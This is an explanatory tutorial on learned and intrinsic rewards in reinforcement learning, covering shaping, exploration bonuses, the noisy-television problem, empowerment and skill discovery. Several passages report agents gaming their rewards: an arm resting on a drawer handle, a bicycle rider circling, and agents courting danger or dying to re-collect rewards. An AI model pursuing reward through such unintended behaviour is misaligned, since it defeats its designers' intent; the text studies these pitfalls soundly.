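# Learned reward models for agents: exploration rewards, goal-reaching rewards and general reward models

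## Rewards, returns and reward models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. A chess program might receive a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and a walking robot might receive a little more for each centimetre it moves forward. Somebody has to write the rule that produces the reward, and no such rule exists yet for most of what people would like a robot or a software assistant to do. Researchers have therefore looked for rewards that an agent can compute from its own experience, and for *reward models*, which are reward rules that a computer learns from data.

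Most of the vocabulary can be explained with one example, in which a robot arm is told to open the middle drawer of a chest of three. The task is close to one in *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Asayesh, Darani and colleagues, 2026), where a real arm had to open the correct small-handled drawer and received no reward for opening a wrong one.

### States, actions and returns

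At each time step, the world is in some state *s*, given by the angles of the arm's joints, the position of the gripper and how far each drawer is open. The arm takes an action *a*, such as a small movement of the gripper, and the world moves to a next state *s'*. The policy π is the rule for choosing actions, and it gives each possible action a probability in every state. The reward function assigns a number *r* to each step. An episode is one run from start to finish.

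Training does not try to raise the reward of any single step. It tries to raise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives in 50 steps is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, now. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

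The value function V(s) is the expected return from state *s* under a given policy. Suppose the arm's policy always succeeds, and the only reward is a 1 when the drawer opens. The value is 0.61 at the start, 50 steps away, and 0.90 when the gripper is on the handle with 10 steps to go, even though the reward in both states is 0. Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the policy.

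### Two rewards for one drawer

The obvious reward is the one just used, which is 1 when the middle drawer is open and 0 at every other step. Researchers call this a sparse reward. It matches the instruction well, but someone still has to define "open". In *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022), a drawer counts as open when it is within 5 cm of a target position of 45 cm, and the episode ends in failure if the robot grasps the wrong handle, loses its grip or pulls too fast.

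The sparse reward is hard to learn from because an untrained arm moves more or less at random. If one random episode in 100,000 opens the middle drawer, the arm will typically go through tens of thousands of episodes with a return of 0, and it can't tell from those returns which of its movements were better. How much this matters depends on the task. Asayesh and colleagues tested RLPD, which adds human demonstrations to the learner's data but otherwise relies on the sparse reward. It reached 95% success on a simulated assembly task, but finished at 0% on a tool-hanging task that takes up to 600 control steps and requires a precise insertion.

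A dense reward gives feedback at every step. The natural choice here is r = −d, where *d* is the distance in metres from the gripper to the middle handle. Each small movement toward the handle raises the reward and each movement away lowers it, so the arm will learn to reach the handle quickly. It may then stop, because touching the handle earns the highest possible reward, 0, whether or not the drawer moves.

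Versions with positive rewards can be worse. One term of the drawer-opening reward in the code of *FOCUS* (2026) is 1/(1 + d²), squared, and then doubled once the gripper is close enough. At the handle, this term equals 2 per step, whether the drawer is open or shut. *FOCUS* combines it with other terms. If a designer instead used it alone, with γ = 0.99, and added a bonus of 1 for opening the drawer, which ends the episode, resting on the handle forever would be worth 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200. The agent would lose nearly all of that return by opening the drawer. This is a small example of reward hacking, obtaining high reward through behaviour the designer did not want.

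### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Reward shaping adds rewards that guide the agent while keeping the sparse reward as the definition of success. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out when the added rewards leave the optimal policies unchanged.

Extra rewards for progress towards a goal can teach an agent not to reach it. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides describe how Randløv and Alstrøm, in 1998, rewarded a learning bicycle rider for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The rider went in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point. In Klassen's toy version, each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If every step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, for a net gain of 1. With no discounting, a rider that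 goes back and forth for long enough earns more than one that reaches the goal.

The remedy is to charge for the way back. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and add to each step's reward

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

If the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward adds 3 to the reward and a step back subtracts 3, so the total reward for the round trip is still −2, as it was without the added guidance.

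Why this leaves the best policy unchanged is a matter of adding up. Over an episode of T steps the discounted shaping rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate potentials cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the term γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero over a long run if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The policy does not affect the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

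The drawer makes this concrete. Let Φ = −d and γ = 0.99, and start the gripper half a metre from the handle. An arm that goes to the handle in one step collects 0.99 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in shaping reward, and nothing more while it stays there. An arm that never moves collects 0.99 × (−0.5) + 0.5 = 0.005 at every step, and over an endless run this also sums to 0.5. The lazy arm gains nothing on the busy one, and the sparse reward for the open drawer decides between them. (It does earn a positive shaping reward for standing still. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward at all; single steps can, and only the total is harmless.)

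*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that when episodes end after finitely many steps, the theorem also requires the potential to be zero in every final state. Otherwise the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) differs between policies and rewards the agent for where it ends. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that any added reward without the potential form, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, can change the best policy in some environment.

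The theorem does not cover how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial Q-values come from the potential. This kind of shaping is therefore an initial guess about values, and how much it helps depends roughly on how good the guess is. The ideal potential would be the value function of the optimal policy, which the learner is already trying to find.

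Experiments only partly support this. The 1999 paper reported large savings in learning time, mostly on small grid worlds. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster, though the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, turned the hand-written dense rewards of 29 simulated robot tasks into potentials and saw no improvement over the task reward alone. They conclude that the guarantee rarely holds in practice. That seems too strong, because the guarantee concerns the best policy, and a training run may stop far short of it. But in the same experiment, policies trained on the raw dense rewards did better than those trained with the potentials or on the task reward alone, which is probably why engineers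 still use dense rewards despite the risks.

Asayesh and colleagues report a more encouraging result. Their added reward is the *change* in how closely the gripper matches a nearby target pose, so waiting near the target earns nothing. On the real drawer, their arm converged in about 7,000 steps, compared with roughly 12,000 for the other methods. This is not a clean test of the theorem, because their target moves during the episode and they also pretrained the policy. A version without the pretraining still beat their closest competitor.

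### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Many exploration rewards use information theory, as do the usual methods for keeping a policy from drifting too far during training. They rely mainly on three quantities.

Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable an outcome is: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). If an arm opens each of the three drawers a third of the time, its choice of drawer has an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If it opens the middle drawer 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, the entropy falls to 0.92 bits.

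Mutual information, I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z), measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. Let Z be an instruction that names each of three drawers equally often, and let X be the drawer the arm opens. If the arm opens the named drawer 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time, the uncertainty about X is 1.58 bits without the instruction and 0.92 bits with it, so the mutual information is 0.66 bits. If the arm ignores its instructions, the mutual information is 0.

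KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how much one probability distribution differs from another: D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)). If Q is a starting policy that opens the three drawers equally often, and P is a trained policy that opens them 10%, 80% and 10% of the time, the divergence of P from Q is 0.66 bits. The divergence of Q from P is 0.74 bits, so unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence depends on the order. D(P‖Q) is infinite if P ever does something that Q never does, which is why penalising it keeps a trained policy to behaviour the starting policy already had some chance of producing. Papers often use natural logarithms, which multiply these figures by 0.69.

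### Four things that are easy to confuse

The reward function is the rule that assigns the numbers during training. For the drawer, it could be three lines of code that read a sensor. A reward model does the same job but is learned from data, perhaps a few thousand videos of drawers that people marked as success or failure. It can therefore be wrong where the sensor would be right, for instance when the gripper hides the drawer from the camera. Researchers use the term loosely. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) call any function R(s, a) a reward model, including one that an engineer writes by hand. The narrower sense, a learned function, is more useful for studying how a learned score behaves outside its training data.

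A value function predicts future reward under a particular policy. With the gripper on the handle, the value is 0.90 for an arm that always goes on to pull and 0 for an arm that always lets go, even though the state and reward function are the same. People confuse value functions with reward functions partly because both are often neural networks that take in a state and output one number, and partly because a good shaping potential is itself an estimate of value.

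A trained agent may pursue a goal other than the one its reward function specifies. The reward function changes the policy during training, and removing it afterwards does not affect the arm's behaviour. Suppose that in every training episode the middle drawer had a brass handle and the other two had steel ones. Pursuing "open the middle drawer" or "open the drawer with the brass handle" would then earn the same return, so training could not favour one goal over the other. If the handles were later swapped, the arm might reach for the wrong drawer. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where the reward was correct throughout training but the agent competently pursues a different goal.

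### Why one reward per task does not scale

Lee and colleagues tested how well people write rewards by asking twelve graduate students, with varying experience of robotics, to write dense rewards for a simulated arm that had to open a cabinet. The students could train a policy, watch videos of it and revise the reward. A standard algorithm trained on their rewards scored 0.44, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is a policy trained on the benchmark's own carefully tuned reward. Two of the twelve had the wrong sign on the distance term and so rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. The students had little time and most were not experts, so 0.44 is not an upper limit on how well people can do.

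Experts write better rewards, but doing so takes more effort. The drawer reward in *Adaptive Compensation for Robotic Joint Failures Using Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has separately weighted terms for distance, the gripper's rotation, having the fingers on either side of the handle, and opening the drawer. *HYPERmotion* (2024) lists eight constants for opening a drawer, with values from 0 to 7.5. Very little of this work can be reused for a different task, such as pouring a glass of water.

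Language models can now do some of the work of writing rewards. In *Text2Reward* (2023), a language model writes the code for a dense reward for opening a cabinet drawer, starting, as the students did, from the distance to the handle. This saves labour, but each task still needs its own program, and the program gets the exact shape of the handle and position of the drawer from the simulator, information that a robot in a real kitchen would not be given.

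There are three main ways to avoid writing a reward for each task. The first is exploration, in which the agent receives an intrinsic reward, computed from its own experience, for things like reaching states it has seldom seen. An arm that keeps trying new things will eventually pull on all three handles, and that experience can be used later when someone specifies a task. The second is learning to reach goals. The policy takes a goal as an extra input, such as a picture of the chest with the middle drawer open, and one rule gives the reward for every goal by measuring whether, or how closely, the current state matches it. The third is learning a single reward model from many tasks. It takes in a video of the arm and the words "open the middle drawer" and returns a number that the agent is trained to increase.

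## Rewards for novelty, surprise and learning

The simplest exploration reward requires only a tally of how often the agent has been in each state. If N(s) is the number of visits to state *s*, the agent earns

r = β/√N(s),

where β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The square root comes from statistics, because the uncertainty in an average of N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus therefore roughly tracks how much the agent still has to learn about a state. In problems with few enough states to count, it also comes with a mathematical bound on how far the agent falls short of the best policy.

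Counting state visits stops working when the agent sees the world through a camera. Two images of the same chest of drawers almost always differ in some pixel, so nearly every image counts as a new state and earns the same bonus.

### Counting states that never repeat

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate, the pseudo-count. It comes from a density model, which gives each image a probability based on the images so far. Let ρ be the probability of an image just before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability of the same image just after. With real counts, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of images. Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

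N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If seeing an image once raises the model's probability for it from 0.01 to 0.02, N̂ is 0.98, as if the agent had seen something similar once before. A familiar image barely changes the model. If the probability rises only to 0.0101, N̂ is about 99.

Bellemare and colleagues tried this on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew in step with the real count, even though the cars were in different places each time. But it was only a fraction of the real count. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) points out that the method also needs a density model that learns more slowly as it trains on more images. If each new image shifts the model by 1%, an image that makes up 1% of the agent's experience has a pseudo-count of about 1 however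 often it has appeared.

### Prediction error

A second family of rewards is based on errors in the agent's forward model, which learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. The exact measure of error is surprisal, −log p(s′ | s, a), which is large when the model gave the actual outcome a low probability. Most implementations instead use the squared distance between the predicted and actual outcomes.

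Predicting every pixel is difficult and mostly pointless. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which Pathak and colleagues introduced in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), predicts a short list of numbers φ(s) that summarises the image. To learn the summary, a second network looks at φ(s) and φ(s′) and guesses which action the agent took between them. The reward is the forward model's error in this summary:

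r = ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖².

Guessing the action requires knowing where the gripper and drawers are, but not how the shadows outside the window are moving. The summary therefore doesn't need to include the shadows, which is why, according to *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent gets no reward for watching events it cannot affect. However, the summary may also leave out things that matter to the task but do not respond immediately to the agent's actions.

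Random network distillation (RND) changes the question the agent has to answer. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a neural network f whose weights are random and never change. A second network, f̂, trains on the agent's images to reproduce f's output, and the reward is the remaining error:

r = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖².

The output of f is meaningless in itself, but useful because f̂ tends to predict it accurately on images like those it has trained on and inaccurately on others. Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the outcome, a model that cannot represent the right answer, and training that fails to find it. Only the first is a sign of novelty. RND removes the second and third, because f always gives the same output for the same image and f̂ can represent f. In a test with handwritten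 digits, the error on a digit was high when f̂ had trained on few examples of it and fell as the number of examples grew. So f̂ did not learn to copy f on every possible image, which would have eliminated the bonus everywhere.

### Changes in what the agent believes

The remaining rewards measure learning more directly. Suppose the agent assigns a probability to each of several theories θ about how the world works. Information gain is the KL divergence of its new beliefs from its old ones after an observation:

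r = D(p(θ | new data) ‖ p(θ | old data)).

The agent can compute this only after it has acted. To plan, it needs an action's expected information gain, H(S′ | s, a) − E[H(S′ | s, a, θ)], which is the entropy of its average forecast minus the average entropy of the separate theories' forecasts. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about what will happen next, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain even if it knew which theory was true.

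Keeping exact beliefs about a neural network's weights takes too much computation, so researchers often train several networks from different random starting points and reward the agent for going where their predictions disagree. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), a study of simulated zebrafish, uses the variance of three networks' predictions as the reward. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) show in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that if the networks output probabilities and represent the agent's theories, a suitable measure of disagreement equals the expected information gain.

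Learning progress is the drop in the agent's prediction error after it learns from an observation, eₙ − eₙ₊₁. To compute it, the agent needs an older model to compare with the current one. The zebrafish study includes a version called γ-progress, whose older model is a slowly updated running average of past weights.

### The noisy television

Suppose the kitchen with the robot arm also has a television that shows one of 100 equally likely pictures at every step. The best possible forecast gives each picture a probability of 1%, so every picture carries log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits of surprise, however long the agent watches. An agent that maximises surprise therefore has no reason to stop watching. Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a curiosity reward in 1991, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that this problem soon appeared.

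Information gain, unlike surprise, stops once the agent knows that the screen is random. Suppose the agent has seen one picture and considers two theories equally likely: the screen is frozen on that picture, or it shows one of 100 equally likely pictures at random each time. A different picture now appears. Its probability was 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so the surprise is log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits. The new picture rules out the frozen screen and raises the belief in the random screen from 50% to 100%, which is an information gain of exactly 1 bit. The other 6.64 bits are noise. From then on, each picture brings 6.64 bits of surprise and no information gain.

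An agent that has to learn all 100 probabilities from scratch takes longer. After n pictures, it gains roughly 99/(2n) nats of information from the next one, or about 0.007 bits at n = 10,000 (a nat is 1.44 bits). If three untrained networks are each certain of a different picture, their average forecast has an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits and each separate forecast has an entropy of 0. Their disagreement is the difference, 1.58 bits. Once all three give every picture a probability of 1%, both entropies are 6.64 bits and the disagreement is 0.

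| Reward | Early on | After 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count, 1/√N | 1 for each new picture | about 0.1 and falling |
| Surprise at the next picture | 7.64 bits in the two-theory example | 6.64 bits, permanently |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | varies while the summary is changing | near 0 if no action affects the screen |
| Random network distillation | high for each new picture | near 0 |
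| Disagreement of three networks | up to 1.58 bits | near 0 |
| Information gain | 1 bit for ruling out the frozen screen | about 0.007 bits and falling |
| Learning progress | positive while forecasts improve | near 0 |

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module ignores the television only if the agent can't change the picture. If pressing a button changes it, the network that guesses the agent's action has to compare the pictures before and after, so the summary includes them again. The agent then earns a reward at every press because the new picture is unpredictable. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a simulated maze with nine rooms, where the agent could switch a television to a random channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

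Having only 100 pictures helps both visit counts and RND. A black-and-white screen of 84 by 84 pixels can show 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ different patterns of static. None would ever repeat, so the bonus would fade only if the agent's networks came to treat all static as alike. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested an agent that carried a noisy television through a maze. RND's reward was highest when the agent was watching the television, and RND did no better than an agent with no exploration reward. The usual claim that RND solves the noisy television problem is therefore too strong. RND's prediction target is not random, but the agent can still find an endless supply of new images.

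### Montezuma's Revenge

Most of the early evidence comes from one Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores an underground temple, avoiding traps and collecting keys that open doors. The first level has 24 rooms, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. An agent that acts at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

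Bellemare and colleagues added a pseudo-count bonus to a standard learning algorithm and ran it five times. Within 50 million frames, the agent consistently got through 15 rooms, at a time when most published agents scored close to zero. One run reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames, but the RND paper later listed the average as 3,700. They also tested the bonus with a different algorithm on 60 Atari games. The number of games in which that algorithm failed to do clearly better than random play fell from 15 to 10 with the bonus. For most of the games, random variation in the agent's actions was already enough.

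RND averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for an average human and 2,497 for the same algorithm without a bonus. One longer run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500. These agents trained on nearly 2 billion frames, about 20 times as many as the pseudo-count agent, so comparing their scores does not show which bonus is better.

The comparison with prediction error is cleaner because Burda and colleagues kept the rest of the RND agent the same and rewarded it for errors in predicting the next state. The score fell to 400. The game was set to repeat the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time, a common way to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. This randomness had the same effect as a television showing unpredictable images. Near a doorway, the agent could not predict which room it would be in next, so it went back and forth between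 the two rooms.

RND helped less in other games. It scored 1,859 on Venture, where the agent without a bonus scored 0, but made little difference on Gravitar and Solaris and earned nothing on Pitfall. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, it rarely finished the first level. The level has four keys and six doors, each key works only once, and the agent must open the last two doors together to finish. It therefore has to walk past easier doors that would give it points immediately, and the novelty bonus was too small to make up for those points.

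*Go-Explore* (2019) got much further by keeping an archive of the places it had reached, returning to one of them and exploring from there. Without this, a fading bonus can leave an agent with no incentive to return to the edge of what it has explored. The original version returned to a place by reloading a saved state of the game. A second phase then used the best routes to train a policy that could cope with random disturbances. The average score on Montezuma's Revenge was 43,763, or 666,474 when the designers supplied knowledge of the game, such as the character's position and room. With that knowledge, it also averaged 59,494 on Pitfall.

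A robot cannot restore a real kitchen to a saved state, as a program can with a game. *First return, then explore* (2020) replaced reloading with a policy that is told which place to return to. Using knowledge of the game, this version averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, and its scores were still rising when training stopped. These results are strong evidence that getting back to a promising place was a large part of the difficulty. They are weaker evidence of how well the method would work where nobody can define a "place" in advance.

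### Playing without a score

In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents with curiosity as their only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and used the games' own scores only for evaluation. They hid the end of each episode from the agents, because in some games a reward for staying alive is enough to produce a high score. Agents using the same kind of summary as the Intrinsic Curiosity Module scored higher than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using a fixed random summary did so in 70%.

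A curious agent got through more than 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the game's emulator broke. In a few games, though, such as Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random play, which is a weak baseline. The researchers suggest that curiosity and score go together because game designers lay out their games to lead players towards new things. A curious agent also avoids dying, because death sends it back to a beginning it has seen many times. Offices and kitchens aren't designed to reward seeking novelty, so these results probably overstate what curiosity alone would achieve there.

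### Separating ignorance from noise

The television problem comes from mixing two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data can remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains however much data the agent collects. One solution is to estimate the noise and subtract it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the formula for an earlier method that does this, AMA, whose reward is the squared prediction error minus λ times the variance that the model predicts. For the television, write each picture as a list of 100 numbers, with a 1 for the picture on the screen and 0 everywhere else. The best forecast is 0.01 for each entry. The total squared error is then 0.99² + 99 × 0.01² = 0.99, the total variance is also 0.99, and with λ = 1 the reward is 0. This works only if the agent estimates the noise correctly. If it mistakes something difficult for something random,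 it will stop trying to learn it.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes a method that rewards learning progress. It compares the current model's error on an observation with the error expected from the previous version of the model, so a screen that both versions predict equally badly gets almost no reward. The paper reports that this method did consistently better than existing ones in noisy and noise-free versions of image, maze and Atari tasks. This answers an older objection that measuring learning progress takes too much computation at scale, at least for tasks of this size.

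Caron and colleagues prove that, as the agent collects data, the information gain approaches zero and the value of every policy approaches its value under the task reward alone. They assume that the next state is a fixed function of the state and action plus random noise, and that the agent's initial beliefs do not rule out the truth. Prediction error has no such guarantee when the world is random. In a small demonstration, they fitted an ensemble to data with one very noisy region. Total uncertainty spiked there even though the ensemble had plenty of data, while the expected information gain stayed low.

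The proof applies in the limit of infinite data, and getting close to that limit can take a lot of data. For one type of model, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the amount of data, d is the number of dimensions of the state and action, and α measures how smooth the world's behaviour is. With α = 1, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data in two dimensions and 4,096 times as much in ten. An agent that chooses its data well may do better.

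A bonus can also fade too quickly. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for suitable density models, information gain is never more than 1/N̂. After 100 visits, information gain is therefore at most 0.01, while the count bonus is still 0.1. Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that no bonus as small as β/N can guarantee nearly optimal behaviour, because the agent may give up on a state before it has enough evidence. So information gain, the reward that works best when there is a television, is in theory too small to guarantee nearly optimal behaviour when there isn't one.

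Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, go further and penalise noise. Their target is information gain minus λ times the irreducible uncertainty. Once the agent understands the television, watching it is worth −6.64λ per step, or −0.66 if λ is 0.1, so the agent avoids it. They tested the idea only on two small grid worlds. The penalty never fades, so a task in a noisy place would stay less attractive even after the agent had learned everything about it. Their results also give a reason for caution about ensembles, because the disagreement among their value estimates collapsed to about 10⁻⁷ and they used a count-based bonus instead.

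### How much the bonus should count

An agent with a task usually maximises a sum, r = r_task + η·r_bonus, where the designer must choose the weight η. The arm described earlier can open the drawer in 50 steps, for a reward of 1 that ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, this reward is worth 0.61 at the start. If the bonus is surprise, watching the television forever is worth 6.64η/(1 − 0.99) = 664η. When η is greater than about 0.0009, the best policy is therefore to watch television and ignore the drawer, and more training will not correct this.

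With information gain, the threshold rises as the bonus shrinks. After 10,000 pictures, the bonus is about 0.007 bits per step, and even if it stopped falling there, the drawer would win for any η below about 0.85. This is a practical reason to prefer bonuses that fade, since one that never fades can permanently change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to change the best policy, but none of these bonuses has the form that guarantee requires.

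Published weights for exploration bonuses offer little guidance because each bonus has its own scale. Bellemare and colleagues used β = 0.05 after a rough search. The large-scale study multiplied the curiosity reward by 0.01 without tuning, and adding it improved the score in four of five Atari games with sparse rewards. The RND agent weighted the task reward by 2 and the bonus by 1, after dividing the bonus by a running estimate of how much its returns varied.

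That agent also estimated the value of the two rewards separately, so that each could have its own discount factor and its own way of handling the end of a game. The estimate for the bonus included bonuses from later games, because an agent that loses all future novelty when it dies becomes too cautious to try a difficult jump. The estimate for the task reward counted only the current game. Otherwise the agent could have repeatedly collected an easy reward near the start and died on purpose to collect it again.

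The bonus still affected the finished policy. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their RND agent had collected all the points it could get reliably, it kept interacting with things that could kill it, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suspect that dangerous situations stayed novel because the agent had rarely survived in them for long. This behavior is harmless in a video game but would be a problem in a robot arm.

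Setting η close to zero can also fail. In the nine-room maze without the television, agents with only the task reward never found the goal, while agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. A designer can start with a large η and reduce it during training, but then has to guess when the agent has explored enough.

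## Rewards for influence, coverage and varied skills

Bonuses for novelty and learning fade as a place becomes familiar. Three other intrinsic rewards are based on influence, coverage and varied skills instead. Empowerment measures how much an agent could change its surroundings from where it is. State-entropy maximisation rewards an agent for spreading its time over many states, and skill discovery rewards it for learning behaviours that lead to recognisably different states.

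### Empowerment

The empowerment of a state *s* is the maximum mutual information between a sequence of n actions and the state that results:

E(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s),

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain that in a world without randomness this is simply the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

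Their main example is an agent on a grid that can move in four directions or stay put. In an open cell, the five actions lead to five different cells, so one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit walls and leave the agent in place, so there are only three outcomes and empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. With two steps, the agent can reach 13 cells from an open position (3.70 bits) and 6 from a corner (2.58 bits). In a 10-by-10 maze, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells).

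The maximum in the definition matters because choosing actions uniformly can give less mutual information. An agent in the corner that picks its five actions equally often stays put 60% of the time, so the mutual information is only 1.37 bits. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives a more extreme example, in which 99 of 100 actions do the same thing. Choosing uniformly gives about 0.08 bits, while empowerment is 1 bit because the agent has two distinct options.

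A television that changes its picture at random adds nothing to an agent's empowerment, since the agent's actions don't affect the picture. But if the agent has a remote control that selects any of 100 channels in one step, its empowerment in front of the screen is at least 6.64 bits, so an empowerment reward can still favour the television even if it is useless.

An empowerment-driven agent can keep its options open without using them. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), such an agent computes the empowerment of each neighbouring state and moves to the one with the highest value. In an empty room it would head away from the walls and could stay in the middle indefinitely. Salge and colleagues say empowerment is not designed for exploration and works best once the agent knows how its surroundings respond.

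Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense and how far ahead it looks. A box that the agent can push and see raises the empowerment of nearby cells, because different routes to the same cell leave the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but not see it, the box makes no difference. Within 100 steps, the agent can reach every cell in the maze from every other, so all cells have the same empowerment at that horizon. There are 5ⁿ possible sequences of n actions, which rules out exact calculation for long horizons.

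Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a practical estimate. It uses an action-guessing network q like the one in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and the reward is

r = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s).

Suppose the policy picks the five actions equally often. In an open cell, a well-trained network always predicts the action correctly, so the reward is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In the corner, three actions leave the agent in place and the network can't distinguish them, so the average reward falls to 1.37 bits. The average reward never exceeds the true empowerment.

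### State entropy

State-entropy maximisation rewards an agent for spreading its time across many states. The occupancy measure d(s) is the discounted share of future time that a policy spends in each state, and the objective is to maximise its entropy, H(d). A state that takes up 1% of the agent's time gives a reward of −log₂ 0.01, or 6.64 bits, per visit, while one that takes up half its time gives 1 bit. For camera images, methods such as APT and RE3 use a network to reduce each image to a short list of numbers, then estimate the entropy from the distance between each new image's list and its nearest neighbours among the stored ones.

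Belikov points out that an agent can have many options while staying in a small area, so high empowerment does not imply wide coverage. Rewarding state entropy also brings back the noisy-television problem. If the picture is part of the state, random pictures can add up to 6.64 bits of entropy without the agent learning or controlling anything.

### Skill discovery

The best-known skill-discovery method is *Diversity Is All You Need* (DIAYN), which Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2019. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a skill number z at random and follows a policy that takes z as an input. A second network, the discriminator, guesses z from the states the agent reaches. The reward is

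r = log q(z | s′) − log p(z),

plus a bonus for varied actions. With four equally likely skills, a state that identifies the skill with certainty earns log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and a state that all four skills visit equally often earns 0. On average, the reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states, so DIAYN resembles empowerment with whole behaviours in place of single actions.

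*Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) contrasts DIAYN with an earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, which learns to choose the more empowering skills in each starting state. DIAYN chooses skills uniformly at random so that each gets the same amount of training. In simulation, DIAYN learned skills that included running, hopping and flipping.

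The three objectives rank the same behaviour differently in an empty 10-by-10 room. The figures are in bits and ignore travel time.

| Behaviour | One-step empowerment | State entropy | Information about which of four skills is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in the middle | 2.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Each skill waits in its own cell near the middle | 2.32 | 2 | 2 |
| Each skill waits in a different corner | 1.58 | 2 | 2 |
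| Every skill spends equal time in all 100 cells | 2.19 on average | 6.64 | 0 |

DIAYN gives the agent no reason to prefer four distant corners to four neighbouring cells, since the discriminator can distinguish the skills either way. Later methods also reward distance. METRA (2024) learns a summary φ(s) of each state, in which states one step apart differ by at most 1. It treats each skill as a direction z and uses the reward (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z. If φ were the position in the room, the "east" skill would earn 1 for each step east, lose 1 for each step west and earn nothing for waiting.

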